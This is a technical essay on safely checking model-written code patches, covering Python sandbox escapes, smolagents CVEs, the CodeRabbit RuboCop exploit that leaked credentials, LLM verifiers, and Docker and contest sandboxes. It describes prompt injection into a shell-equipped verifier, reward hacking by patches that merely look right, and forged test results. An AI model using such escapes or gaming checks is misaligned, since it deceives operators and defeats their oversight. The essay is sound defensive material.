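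pysandbox was the most thorough attempt to do better. Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, recounts its history. He released it in June 2010, and three months later someone found the first way out. He blocked it, and someone found another. In late 2013 a security contest produced two more in less than a day. One used an error message to read files from the disk, because Python shows the offending line when it reports a syntax error. Each repair also removed something useful, and eventually a program inside pysandbox could not even delete an entry from a dictionary. Stinner had originally hoped to make pysandbox part of Python. After three years he concluded that its design was wrong and that the whole Python process belonged inside an external sandbox.

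### Why hiding names is not enough

Stinner's difficulty came from the way Python connects its objects. A name such as `open` is only a label for a function in memory. If the checker removes the label, the function remains, and other objects may still refer to it. Python exposes many of these references so that programmers can inspect a running program, which is called introspection. Code can use them to get from an object to its class, from a class to related classes, and from a function to the global names of the module that defined it. It can also use an error report to reach the calls that were in progress, which may include the checker's own.

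Let A be the set of objects that the candidate can name when it starts, and draw an arrow from each object to every object it refers to. The restriction holds only if no path of arrows leads from A to a dangerous object. Hiding a name removes one object from A but leaves every other path to that object open. A filter that searches the source text for forbidden names can also miss a name that the program assembles while it runs, because that name need not appear in the text.

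Stinner counted more than 126,000 lines of C in two of the main directories of Python 3.4, and any of them might open an unexpected path. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes Stinner's later remark that the text type `str` alone, which no one would think of blocking, has about 20,000 lines.

RestrictedPython compiles a subset of Python and lets the operator decide which attributes and built-in functions a program may use. It is still maintained, with a release in May 2026, but its makers state that it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment". Plone, a system for managing websites, uses it for short scripts by site administrators. Collective Ambidexterity's *About RestrictedPython* explains that Plone permits imports from only a few modules because no one can vet the whole library. RestrictedPython seems sensible for short scripts by people the operator more or less trusts, but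 a checker of patches has to handle whatever a repository contains.

### The record of smolagents

smolagents has repeated much of this history in about a year. Its agents write each action as a piece of Python, so it needs to run model-written code constantly. By default it uses an interpreter of its own, which limits imports, caps the number of operations and carries out only operations that its developers have defined. In an older edition of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the developers called the interpreter "designed for security". They conceded that it was not watertight, but said they had never seen it cause damage.

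Security researchers then reported a series of flaws, which public databases record under CVE numbers:

- In July 2025, NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* described a way to run arbitrary code through modules and functions that the interpreter allowed. Version 1.17.0 fixed it.
- In September 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) reported an escape through special attributes of the kind that introspection uses. The attacker first has to trick the model into writing the code, for example through planted text. Version 1.21.0 contained the repair.
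- In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) described how code in the interpreter could use a library for web requests to make the host contact addresses of the attacker's choosing.
- In March 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* reported that the repair of the September flaw was incomplete.

The interpreter avoids Python's own way of running code but still handles ordinary Python objects from the process around it, so the references between those objects remain. Allowing more modules increases the risk. *Autonomous AI Agents*, an analysis by the security company NCC Group, advises against extending the list of permitted imports, and the web-request flaw shows why.

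Hugging Face no longer defends the interpreter as a security measure, and its current documentation says it is not a security sandbox. Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, describes the interpreter's restrictions as "best-effort mitigations only" and tells users not to run untrusted code in it. The earlier report of no damage may well have been true, since users mostly ran models they had chosen themselves and such restrictions stop many accidents.

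### Interpreters that start with nothing

Makers of separate interpreters can fairly reply that this record concerns attempts to remove capabilities from full Python. An interpreter can also start with no access and receive only the functions that the host program gives it, so the set A contains nothing dangerous unless the operator puts it there.

Starlark, a small Python-like language that Google developed to describe software builds, takes this approach. It has no built-in way to open a file or reach the network. In its standard form it also forbids `while` loops and recursion, so every program ends eventually. A simple `median` function that uses `sorted` and indexing runs in it unchanged, but a typical Python repository won't run because Starlark has no classes, exception handling or Python standard library.

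PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, kept far more of the language. Its sandboxed version runs the interpreter in a separate process and passes every request for system access to a host program (Coghlan, 2014, *Reviving restricted mode?*). When Stinner gave up on pysandbox, Fijalkowski (2013), in a message also titled *The pysandbox project is broken*, replied that PyPy's sandbox offered both full Python and security. Stinner had not tried PyPy's sandbox, but he had heard that the difficulty moved into the host's policy, which has to define what each request may do.

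WebAssembly is the more common choice today. It is an instruction format for a simple virtual machine, and many languages can compile to it. A WebAssembly program works in its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions its host supplies. Many runtimes can also limit the number of instructions a program executes, which stops endless loops. smolagents offers a version that combines Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, with Deno, a JavaScript runtime that denies access to files and the network by default. Deno's restrictions matter because Pyodide lets Python code call the JavaScript around it.

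Limited compatibility is again the main drawback. Pyodide runs ordinary Python, including classes and most of the standard library. But a package with parts in C needs a special build, and a program inside Pyodide can't start other programs or open ordinary network sockets. Test suites that launch a server or call a command-line tool will therefore fail whether or not the patch is correct. The protection also depends on which functions the operator exposes. For example, a function that can fetch any web address gives the candidate the same access.

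For isolated functions such as `median`, a small interpreter may be the best choice because it is fast and leaves little to attack. Checking whole repositories usually requires normal Python in a separate process.

### A plain child process

A child process solves most of the ordinary faults for a few extra lines:

```python
run = subprocess.run(
    ["/opt/checker/bin/python", "-I", "/opt/checker/run_median.py"],
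    input="[4, 1, 3, 2]", text=True, capture_output=True,
    timeout=5, env={},
)
```

The stored script `run_median.py` loads the candidate, calls it on the list and prints the answer. If the function never returns, the parent kills the child process after five seconds and records a fail. An exit call ends only the child. Sorting the list in place changes only the child's copy, and a replaced `statistics.median` lasts only until the child ends. Each attempt also starts with an empty table of loaded modules, so the checker can't test an old version by mistake.

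The timeout kills the child process but may not kill other processes that the child has started. `capture_output` stores everything the child prints in the parent's memory, so a candidate that prints endlessly could exhaust that memory before the timeout. Stinner moved pysandbox to a child process shortly before he abandoned the project, and he listed limits on output and memory among the advantages. But he could no longer exchange objects easily, because everything had to pass between the processes as bytes.

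The format of those bytes also affects safety. Python's `pickle` format can rebuild almost any object, but loading a pickle can run code that its sender chose. If the parent loads one from the child, the candidate can again run code in the agent's process. By default, smolagents' remote executors accept only JSON, a text format for plain data, and Hugging Face advises against allowing `pickle` unless the operator fully trusts the environment that runs the code. For `median`, the child needs to send only a number.

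The child process protects much less against a manipulated patch, because it still has the operator's access to files and the network. The empty `env` stops it from inheriting credentials, but it can still read those in configuration files. On Linux, a process can also usually inspect other processes of the same user, including the environment they started with, so the agent's key is safe only if the child runs under a different account. Notebook kernels have the same limits. Shemyakov's *Setting Up a Secure Python Sandbox for LLM Agents* runs generated code in a separate kernel but relies on a container around it for security. Closing these gaps requires restrictions that the operating system enforces.

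OpenAI recognised this when it released HumanEval in 2021. Its evaluation program ran each candidate in a child process with a time limit and disabled a long list of destructive functions. OpenAI still warned users not to run the program outside a robust security sandbox, and it commented out the line that executed the candidate so that users would have to read the warning before enabling it. For its own experiments, OpenAI used containers with an extra layer between the code and the host's kernel.

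Evaluation tools now normally include that outer layer. SWE-bench uses containers, and Rabin and colleagues describe centrally managed containers as a common way to deploy systems that assess models. smolagents supports four container or cloud services besides its WebAssembly option. Running code without it persists mainly in tutorials and private experiments. Guidance's tutorial, for example, downloads HumanEval's problems and tests as a dataset, without OpenAI's evaluation program, and runs them with its own unprotected `exec`.

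## Judging code without running it

A static check examines the text of a candidate without running it, so an endless loop in `median` can't hang the check and a stray `sys.exit(0)` can't end it.

Safety is not the only attraction. Parsing a typical source file takes a few milliseconds, and the checker doesn't need the project's packages, database or test data. The same version of a tool also gives the same answer for the same file every time, whereas a test result can change with the clock, the network or the order in which the tests run. A static check also covers lines that no test reaches. Suppose a patched `median` begins with a guard against empty lists:

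```python
def median(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        raise ValeuError("empty list")
```

Neither list in the acceptance check is empty, so the check would miss the misspelling of `ValueError`. A linter finds it because neither the file nor Python defines `ValeuError`.

A static check can sometimes find an error that a test run hides. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) is about agents that write scripts for chip-design software through a Python library called PyAether. Importing the library gives Python the names of all its functions, whether or not the functions behind them exist. An agent can therefore call an invented function, test its script and see no error. Before the agent submits, the paper's static checker looks for four known mistakes: invented functions, wrong argument names, plain Python values where the library needs its own types,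 and errors that the script catches and ignores. The checker raised no false alarms on 158 reference solutions, but the paper makes no claim about other scripts.

Such rules work well because they are specific to one library. A general-purpose check reveals much less about whether `median` is right.

### From text to tree

The unrepaired function might look like this:

```python
def median(numbers):
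    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]
```

Python's own parser is available through the function `ast.parse`, which works in three steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces: `def`, `median`, `(`, `numbers` and so on. It also marks where the indented block begins and ends.
2. It matches the tokens against Python's grammar. The word `def`, a name, a list of parameters in brackets, a colon and a block together make a function definition. If a bracket is missing, no rule fits and the parser reports a syntax error.
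3. It returns the result as a syntax tree, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
Module
└─ FunctionDef: median
   ├─ arguments: numbers
   └─ Return
      └─ Subscript
         ├─ Call: sorted(numbers)
         └─ BinOp: len(numbers) // 2
```

The tree records a call to something named `sorted`, but Python has not looked up that name, let alone called it.

The parser accepts this function, although it returns 3 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]` instead of 2.5. A type checker would accept it too, since the function takes a list of numbers and returns a number. The version that computes the mean would also pass both checks. Parsing is therefore useful only for rejecting patches with syntax errors, which could not have run.

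### Which checks run the candidate's code

Some tools that programmers call static still load and run parts of the repository they examine. The table lists common checks, starting with those that run none of the repository's code.

| Check | An error it can find | What it may run from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A missing bracket | Nothing |
| Compiling Python to bytecode | `return` outside a function | Nothing |
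| Type checking | Text where the function needs a list of numbers | Plug-ins named in the configuration |
| Linting | A misspelled or unused name | The configuration file, or extensions it names |
| Building | A missing or incompatible package | Build scripts and macros |
| Collecting tests | An import that fails | Test files, set-up files and the code they import |

Compiling catches slightly more errors than parsing. According to Python's *ast* page, the line `return 42` on its own produces a valid tree, but the compiler rejects it because a `return` has to be inside a function. The compiler produces bytecode but does not run it.

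Type checkers also work from the text. mypy, a type checker for Python, does not import the modules it checks, but it does import any plug-ins named in its configuration file. The TypeScript compiler is safer in this respect, because plug-ins listed in `tsconfig.json` affect only code editors.

Linters often let projects add their own rules, which usually means loading code from the project. ESLint, a JavaScript linter, reads its settings from `eslint.config.js`, which is a JavaScript program. ESLint's *new config system part 2* (2022) explains that ESLint looks for this file in the current directory and then in each directory above it. The file can load plug-ins and parsers from other files with `import` statements, as ESLint's *migration guide* describes. If a patch changes `eslint.config.js` and the checker runs ESLint in that directory, the patch's code runs before ESLint examines any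 code.

RuboCop, a linter for Ruby, can run code through its configuration file, `.rubocop.yml`, even though the file's plain data format makes it look safer. The file may contain a `require` entry that names Ruby files. According to RuboCop's *Extensions* page, RuboCop passes these names directly to Ruby's loading function, which runs the files. The developers don't plan to remove this feature, since it supports internal extensions such as custom rules, according to RuboCop's *Plugin Configuration* page.

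Build tools routinely run project code. If a Rust package contains a file called `build.rs`, Rust's build tool Cargo compiles and runs it before building the rest, for example to locate a C library. The Rust compiler also runs procedural macros, which are functions that generate more code. Even `cargo check`, which looks for compile errors without producing a finished program, runs both. Compiling a single C++ file, as Fischer and colleagues do for their scientists, involves no build script, and the compiler's full type checking catches errors that linting R misses. However, a C++ compiler reads any file that the source names in an `#include` line, and its error messages may include text from that file.

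Test collection runs code, though it is easy to mistake for a static check. pytest, the most common test runner for Python, has an option, `--collect-only`, that lists the tests without running them. But pytest needs to import the test files, which runs their top-level code. A test file for `median` would import `stats.py`, so listing the tests would run the candidate as well. pytest's *Changing standard (Python) test discovery* gives the example of a `setup.py` that contains only a division by zero, which raises an error if collection imports the file. pytest's *Writing plugins* lists the code that pytest loads even earlier: plug-ins from installed packages, then the set-up files called `conftest.py` in the test directories and the directories above them, and then any plug-ins that those files name.

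The operator can usually keep type checkers and linters from running the candidate's code by supplying their configuration and plug-ins from a stored copy and turning off the automatic search for others. This doesn't work for builds or test collection, whose purpose is to load the project, so they belong in the sandbox with the tests.

### Crashes and exhaustion in the parser

Parsing a candidate doesn't run it, but according to the Python documentation, a sufficiently large or complex string can still crash the interpreter. This happens because deeply nested code makes Python's parser and compiler call themselves repeatedly, and each call uses some of the stack, a limited area of memory. Storchaka (2018), in *Stack overflow when parse long expression to AST*, reported that a single expression of about 400 kilobytes was enough to overflow the stack. Python has since replaced its parser, but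 the documentation still includes the warning.

The checker can't catch such a crash with `except`, so if it parses candidates in the agent's process, the agent stops too.

The same documentation describes a related problem with `ast.literal_eval`, which reads plain values such as numbers and lists from text. The function can't run Python code, and the documentation once called it "safe" but now calls that description misleading. A fairly small input can exhaust memory or crash the process, and some inputs use excessive processor time. The documentation therefore advises against using the function on untrusted data.

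Operators shouldn't count on Python's developers to remove these risks. A 2018 mailing-list discussion, *Correct way for writing Python code without causing interpreter crashes*, relays the Python security team's view that no change was necessary. The team considered the crash too close to running arbitrary code, which Python doesn't try to protect against.

The remedies are simple. The checker can refuse very large files and parse the rest in a separate process with limits on memory and time. On Linux, the stored script could look like this:

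```python
# parse_only.py: the checker starts this as a separate process
import ast, resource, sys

resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (2**29, 2**29))   # 512 MiB of memory
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (5, 5))          # 5 seconds of processor time

source = sys.stdin.buffer.read(200_001)
if len(source) > 200_000:
    sys.exit("file too large")
ast.parse(source)
print("parsed")
```

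The checker should also set its own time limit, in case the child process stalls without using the processor. It should continue only if the child exits normally and has printed `parsed`. As in a test run, a crash or an exceeded limit counts as a fail. The 200,000-byte limit is arbitrary. It is generous for handwritten code, but some repositories contain larger generated files, such as data tables, and would need a higher limit.

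### The CodeRabbit case

CodeRabbit is a service that reviews pull requests with AI and, according to its website, covered about a million repositories in 2025. It asks a model for comments and also runs dozens of linters and similar tools on the changed files. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) of Kudelski Security describes how one of those linters gave him access to CodeRabbit's production system. He published the account in August 2025, seven months after CodeRabbit fixed the flaw.

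The linter was RuboCop. CodeRabbit searched each repository for a `.rubocop.yml` file and passed it to RuboCop. Amiet signed up for a free trial and opened a pull request in his own private repository. The pull request contained a configuration file with a `require` entry, and the Ruby file that the entry named. RuboCop loaded the Ruby file, which sent the CodeRabbit server's environment variables to a machine Amiet controlled. CodeRabbit had isolation for its external tools, but RuboCop was running outside it.

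The variables included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a GitLab access token, an encryption password, and a database's address, user name and password. The most serious item was the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. Users who install the app let it read and change code in the repositories they select. Anyone with the key could act as the app and copy private repositories, alter code or replace the files that a project offers for download.

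Amiet's title may overstate what the GitHub key alone allowed when it refers to write access to a million repositories. That figure came from CodeRabbit, and he notes that it probably included repositories on GitLab and other platforms. The GitHub app had more than 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository and possibly many. To avoid disrupting the service, he tested the key on only a few installations, including CodeRabbit's own, where he could list the company's private repositories.

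CodeRabbit's model posted a comment on the pull request warning of a critical security risk, while the service ran the code anyway. A review can't protect the machine if the linter runs regardless of the result.

Amiet reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit acknowledged it the same day, switched RuboCop off and replaced the exposed credentials within hours. By 30 January it had confirmed a fix that moved RuboCop into the sandbox. The company also checked whether any other tool was running outside the sandbox and added automatic enforcement to prevent a recurrence.

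According to its current documentation, CodeRabbit now runs RuboCop with a configuration that it generates or wraps itself, allows only a short list of `require` entries, and skips RuboCop if the repository's configuration file contains an unsafe one. Skipping is reasonable for a service that only gives advice. In an acceptance check, it would let a patch avoid the linter by adding an unsafe entry, so a skipped check should never count as a pass.

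Amiet doubts that anyone could block every way of getting dozens of constantly changing tools to run code. He recommends assuming that any of them may run untrusted code, isolating them all, and giving them no environment variables and, where possible, no network access. This is a good default for every tool that checks model-written patches except a plain parser, which needs only the limits described above.

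### Searching for dangerous names

A checker can also search the candidate for functions that could do harm, such as `open` or `eval`, and reject any file that uses them. A plain text search would wrongly reject a `median` function containing the comment "no eval needed". A search of the syntax tree ignores comments and can distinguish the built-in function `compile` from the harmless `re.compile`, which prepares a text pattern.

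*SeqMaestro* (2026) has a model write small functions for analysing genetic sequences, and inspects the code carefully before running it. It accepts imports only from a short list, refuses `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` and `getattr`, and rejects attributes whose names begin with a double underscore, which Python uses for introspection. Only imports and function definitions may appear at the top level of a file. The tool then compiles the same syntax tree that it inspected, so nothing can change between the inspection and the run. Even so, the paper concludes that these measures stop only accidents and casual misuse, and that only isolating the process can stop a patient adversary.

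Searching a program's syntax tree, like searching its text, misses names that the program assembles while it runs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a check that keeps one part of a program from importing another and has this gap. The paper accepts the gap because the check is meant to stop a maintainer from adding a convenient import, not to stop an attacker.

A better scanner could find some of these cases, but no scanner can find them all without also rejecting safe code. If a program P never opens a file, and we add a final line that opens one, the new program opens a file only if P finishes. A scanner that could always predict whether a program will open a file could therefore predict whether P will finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

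A scanner can avoid missing anything if it rejects whatever it can't prove harmless. This works best when the code is short and has a narrow purpose. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that writes small programs to look up drug information. The system forbids classes, `while` loops and several other constructs, permits imports from four standard modules, and blocks introspection while the program runs. It rejects fewer than 1 percent of the programs and falls back on an ordinary search when it does. These rules would also reject ordinary code in repository patches, where a checker has no such fallback.

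Name scanning also does little to prevent a false pass. A `median` function that hard-codes 2 and 2.5 as the answers for the check's two lists contains no dangerous name.

The method is still useful as an early filter for mistakes. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 checks to model-written control programs before running them. Six concern security, and the others look for faults such as unguarded divisions or missing return values. The models occasionally wrote code that the security checks prohibit, such as functions that store data on themselves between calls. Rejecting a program at this stage takes almost no time or compute and shows the agent what to change, but programs that pass still need to run in a sandbox.

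### Letting a model judge by reading

A language model can look for semantic errors that a parser doesn't detect. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested how well a model can predict test results without running the tests. Their verifier is an agent that can search and read a repository in up to 100 steps. It can't run the repository's code or tests, but it can run small scripts of its own to check how Python behaves.

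The verifier receives two patches for the same problem and must decide whether they are "equivalent modulo tests", meaning that every test in the project's suite gives the same result for both. If one is known to be correct, the answer shows whether the other would pass.

Ugare and Chandra compared two ways of asking a model whether two patches would give the same test results. In the standard version, the model reasons freely and answers yes or no. In the version they call semi-formal, the model must fill in a template by stating what each patch changes, tracing each relevant test through the code for both patches, and giving either a test that would distinguish them or a reason why none exists. The template is in ordinary language, so a program can't verify the argument the way it could verify a mathematical proof. They consider formal proof impractical for arbitrary repositories because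 someone would first have to define the meaning of every language and framework involved.

One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Two patches were supposed to print the last two digits of a year, so that 476 becomes 76. One of them called `format`. Reasoning freely, the model assumed this was Python's built-in function and concluded that the patches were equivalent. With the template, it looked for the definition and found that the file had its own `format` function, which expects a date and fails when given a number.

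The first experiment used 170 pairs of patches, chosen to be difficult, from SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the verifier, the template raised accuracy from 78.2 to 88.8 percent, but the average number of steps rose from 10 to 28. With the template, the model misjudged 7 of the 100 equivalent pairs (93.0 percent accuracy) and 12 of the 70 non-equivalent pairs (82.9 percent). The 12 errors are more worrying, because a checker that compared candidates with a correct patch would have accepted a wrong one.

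The second experiment was closer to an acceptance check. The verifier compared 200 patches from another agent, half of them correct, with the developers' own fix, and it could read the tests. The results were as follows:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, patches only | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One reply, with the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
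| Exploring the repository, free reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring the repository, template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A simple measure of similarity between the two texts reached 73 percent, with a threshold that Ugare and Chandra chose using the same 200 patches.

An accuracy of 93 percent means 14 errors in 200 verdicts. How many bad patches a gate would let through also depends on the patches it receives. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, a the share of wrong candidates that the gate accepts, and b the share of correct candidates that it rejects. The share of wrong patches among those accepted is then

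w = a(1 − p) / (a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p).

The overall accuracy doesn't show how the 14 errors divide between a and b. If they divide evenly, a and b are both 7 percent, and w is also 7 percent when half of the candidates are correct. If all 14 were wrong patches that the verifier accepted, w would be about 12 percent. If the errors divide evenly but only one candidate in five is correct, as might happen on hard tasks, w rises to 23 percent. With the error rates from the more difficult first experiment, w is about 16 percent when half of the candidates are correct.

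These figures probably overstate how accurate the method would be in most uses. The verifier had a correct patch for comparison, which exists in training data but not when an agent repairs a new bug. Without one, the task seems much harder. The reviewing models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments were right only about half the time, though on very different tasks. Ugare and Chandra also acknowledge that the models may have seen SWE-bench problems in training. But newer models may well do better than the two they tested.

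In most of the remaining errors in the second experiment, Opus 4.5 assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed the behaviour of an outside library from its function names, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. The template doesn't always help. When the task was to find the faulty lines behind 90 Java bugs, the template raised the share that Opus 4.5 located within five guesses from 43.3 to 47.8 percent, but Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 31.1 to 30.0 percent. The template can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In one question about code, the model traced five functions but missed a later check that made the problem it raised irrelevant, and it gave a confident wrong answer.

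The agent that wrote the 200 patches was trying to solve the problem, not to mislead a reader. Ugare and Chandra propose the method as a cheap source of rewards for training, but the 7 percent error rate could grow during training. A model that earns rewards by convincing a verifier may learn to write patches that look right, with reassuring names and comments. A manipulated patch could also contain instructions to the verifier. The verifier can use a shell, so these instructions could lead it to run a harmful command. It therefore needs a sandbox, even though it is only supposed to read.

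Reading code is most useful when running it is difficult, for instance when a project takes hours to build or depends on hardware the operator doesn't have. It is also useful for ranking candidates before the tests run, since a ranking mistake only wastes some test time. If tests are available and the project builds, running the tests in a sandbox gives direct evidence of what the code does.

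## Running the tests in a sandbox

A checker can find out whether the patched `median` returns 2.5 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]` by calling it. Static checks generally can't determine this, and a model that only reads the code can get it wrong.

A run also tests the code together with the Python version, packages and files that the project uses. If the new `median` imports a function that Python added only recently, the code may look right to a reader but will fail at once on an older version. Most projects already have tests and a command that starts them, so the operator doesn't have to build a separate tool for every kind of error. Programming contests have long checked code by running it. In 2006, Forišek's *Security of Programming Contest Systems* described the canonical method as compiling a submission, running it on prepared inputs and checking its output.

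A sandbox makes it acceptable to run model-written code by limiting what the code can access and how many resources it can use. It doesn't improve the tests.

### The Linux mechanisms

Docker and similar programs build containers from several Linux kernel mechanisms. A container that lacks one of these mechanisms can look the same from outside but protect much less.

Namespaces give a group of processes its own version of a resource that processes normally share. With its own mount namespace, the candidate has a separate file tree and no path to files outside it. A process ID namespace hides the processes outside it. A new network namespace contains only a loopback interface, so programs in the sandbox can connect to each other but not to anything outside it. A user namespace can map the root account inside the container to an ordinary account on the host.

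Control groups, or cgroups, limit what a set of processes consumes together, including memory, processor time and the number of processes. Linux also has older resource limits, which the parsing script in the previous section used, but most of these apply to each process separately. If the limit is 10 seconds of processor time, a candidate that starts 20 processes can use 200 seconds. With a cgroup that allows q processors and a deadline of T seconds, the total can't exceed

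q × T

however many processes the candidate starts. One processor and a 30-second deadline give at most 30 seconds.

Seccomp filters restrict system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process or do anything else beyond calculation. Linux has more than 300 of them. The filter is a small program that the kernel runs at every call. It examines the call's number and arguments, then allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. It can't follow an argument that points to text, such as a file name, so it can forbid opening files altogether but can't protect one particular file. File permissions and the mount namespace can do that. The filter's main benefit is that it keeps the candidate from reaching rarely used parts of the kernel and any flaws in them.

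### One run from start to finish

For the `median` tests, a Docker command could look like this. All the numbers are illustrative.

```bash
docker run --name check-0417 \
  --user 10001:10001 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=256m \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/incoming/0417.diff,dst=/in/patch.diff,readonly \
  --network none \
  --cpus 1 --memory 1g --memory-swap 1g --pids-limit 64 \
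  --log-driver none \
  registry.example/stats-check@sha256:<digest> \
  /opt/check/run
```

1. Docker creates a fresh environment from an image, a stored file tree that holds Python, the packages, the original repository and the tests. The digest after `sha256:` depends on the image's contents, so it always refers to the same image. A label such as `latest` could refer to a different one tomorrow. The checker should download the image before the clock starts.
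2. The patch enters as a read-only file. A stored script copies the repository to `/tmp` and applies the patch there. If a strange file path confuses the patching tool, the damage stays in the sandbox.
3. The candidate receives no credentials. Docker doesn't pass the checker's own environment variables to the container, but the operator must also keep keys out of the image and the mounted files.
4. The code runs as an ordinary user. `--cap-drop ALL` removes the special powers into which Linux divides the rights of root, and `no-new-privileges` prevents programs such as `sudo` from restoring them.
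5. The candidate can write only to `/tmp`, apart from a few small system areas that Docker sets up. The repository's original copy and the test files are read-only.
6. `--network none` leaves the container with the loopback interface alone.
7. The cgroup options allow one processor, 1 GB of memory with no swap space, and 64 processes. Files in `/tmp` occupy memory here, so they count towards the 1 GB as well as their own limit of 256 MB.
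8. The container runs a stored script by its full path and takes no command from the repository or the model.
9. After 30 seconds of real time, the checker runs `docker rm --force check-0417`. Killing the `docker run` command would not be enough, because the container belongs to a background service and would carry on. When the first process in a process ID namespace dies, the kernel kills all the others, including any that the candidate started in the background.
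10. The checker keeps the first and last 500 kilobytes of output and discards the middle. Test runners usually print their summary at the end, so keeping only the beginning could lose it. `--log-driver none` matters because Docker otherwise writes everything the container prints to a file on the host.
11. The checker removes the container even if the tests finish early, and nothing from it enters the next run.

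Before removing the container, the checker should look up in Docker whether the container started and how it ended. Docker uses exit status 125 for its own failures, but a candidate can also exit with 125. A checker that relied on the exit status alone would record such a candidate as invalid, and perhaps keep retrying it, instead of recording a fail.

The operator can choose the time and memory limits by measuring a correct patch. If it needs 8 seconds and 300 MB, then limits of 30 seconds and 1 GB leave room for slower runs. Generous limits avoid rejecting correct code and add little overhead, since only faulty candidates use them up.

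The following table pairs faults and hostile acts with these restrictions:

| Fault or hostile act | Restriction that contains it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | Real-time deadline, one processor | Using the processor until the deadline |
| Sleeping or waiting forever | Real-time deadline | Delaying other checks until the deadline |
| Exhausting memory | Cgroup memory limit, no swap | Ending its own run, which counts as a fail |
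| Starting processes without end | Process limit | Using all 64 places |
| Deleting or overwriting files | Read-only mounts | Damaging its own copy in `/tmp` |
| Filling the disk | Size limit on `/tmp` | Filling 256 MB |
| Printing without end | Bounded reading, no log file | Pushing useful messages out of the part that the checker keeps |
| Reading credentials | No credentials in the environment, image or mounts | Reading everything else in the image, including the tests |
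| Sending data out or attacking other machines | Network namespace without a connection | Passing on information through its output and running time |
| Leaving a process behind | Process ID namespace, forced removal | Running until the removal |
| Altering tools for the next candidate | Fresh environment for every run | Altering later steps of its own run |
| Exploiting a flaw in the kernel | Seccomp filter, no capabilities | Exploiting flaws in the calls that remain open |
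| Forging the test result | None of these | A false pass |

### What programming contests learned

Contest organisers met most of these problems early, because contestants submit code for automatic judging and have a reason to cheat. Forišek sorted the attacks by whether they happen during compilation, execution or some other point in the contest. He knew people had attempted many of them, and he tried almost all on test installations of contest systems.

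The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, introduced a time limit for compilation after one contestant's legitimate program took about 90 seconds to compile. IOI 2025's *Grading Environment* warns that recent versions of the GCC compiler may use excessive resources on code that creates a list with a large fixed size. A sandbox that covers only the test run would not limit the resources used by compilation.

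One attack in Forišek's collection required write access to the place where the judging system kept its tools. The submission produced no answers and replaced the program that compared answers with the correct ones. The judge then ran the replacement, which reported a perfect match and deleted itself. Other submissions saved time by storing results in a temporary file during one test and reusing them in the next. A fresh environment for each run removes the temporary file, but the comparison program also needs to be somewhere the candidate can't write to.

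Limiting only processor time also proved inadequate, because a program that sleeps or waits for something that never arrives uses almost none and can block the judge indefinitely. Forišek therefore recommends a real-time limit as well. He also argues that the correct answers and other contestants' submissions should ideally not be on the testing machine. Even a verdict alone reveals something about the secret tests. By submitting repeatedly, a contestant can piece the tests together, and so can an agent in a repair loop.

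Contest sandboxes have since moved to the mechanisms that containers use. The contest system Moe had an older sandbox based on ptrace, which lets one process pause and inspect another. *A New Contest Sandbox* (Mareš and Blackham, 2012) presented a newer sandbox for Moe, based on kernel containers, that became the program Isolate. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) reports that graders still need to run potentially malicious code, but that by 2021 contest systems routinely used sandboxes based on namespaces and control groups, such as Isolate. Organisers can also use an existing sandbox. Chávez, González and Ponce built the Mexican olympiad's platform around minijail, a sandbox from the ChromiumOS project (*omegaUp*, 2014).

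Isolate's manual describes much the same sequence as the Docker run above: initialise the sandbox, copy in the program and its input, run it, fetch the output and clean up. By default, the program cannot start other processes. If a task needs them, the operator can turn on control groups, which make Isolate's memory and time limits apply to all the processes together. Other machine settings can undermine these limits. The IOI's technical checklist includes disabling swap space, because a program that has used up its memory may otherwise continue by using disk space.

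Contests also need precise timing so that slow algorithms fail where fast ones pass. Mareš (2011), in *Fairness of Time Constraints*, explains that modern hardware and operating systems are designed for high throughput, which makes repeatable time limits hard to achieve. At IOI 2025, the organisers switched off Turbo Boost, Hyper-Threading and CPU scaling on the grading machines, which made timing more repeatable. A patch checker can usually avoid the problem because its deadline only has to stop runaway code, so it can be several times longer than a correct patch needs.

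### What university courses got wrong

In *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems*, Gast and colleagues examined 11 systems that tested students' code in university computer science classes between October 2023 and February 2024. All 11 ran the code in containers or virtual machines, as earlier literature had recommended, but each had at least one vulnerability. The study lists 13 types of vulnerability.

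Most of the faults came from what the operators had put inside the sandbox or allowed it to reach. Five systems exposed the reference solution, although the tests didn't need it. At least four allowed outgoing connections to the Internet, and three ran the students' code as root. On four systems, students could edit the file that defined the steps of the test run. One system gave the container access to the Docker service itself, which is close to giving it control of the host. Another used a virtual machine program so old that code could escape it through published flaws.

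The most common credential leak came from GitLab, a platform for hosting and testing code, which six systems used with a private store of container images. GitLab passed the password for that store to every container in an environment variable. Gast and colleagues found no mention of this in the documentation, and none of the operators had removed the variable. On at least three of the six systems, the password also allowed changes to the images, so a student could have replaced the image in which everyone else's code ran.

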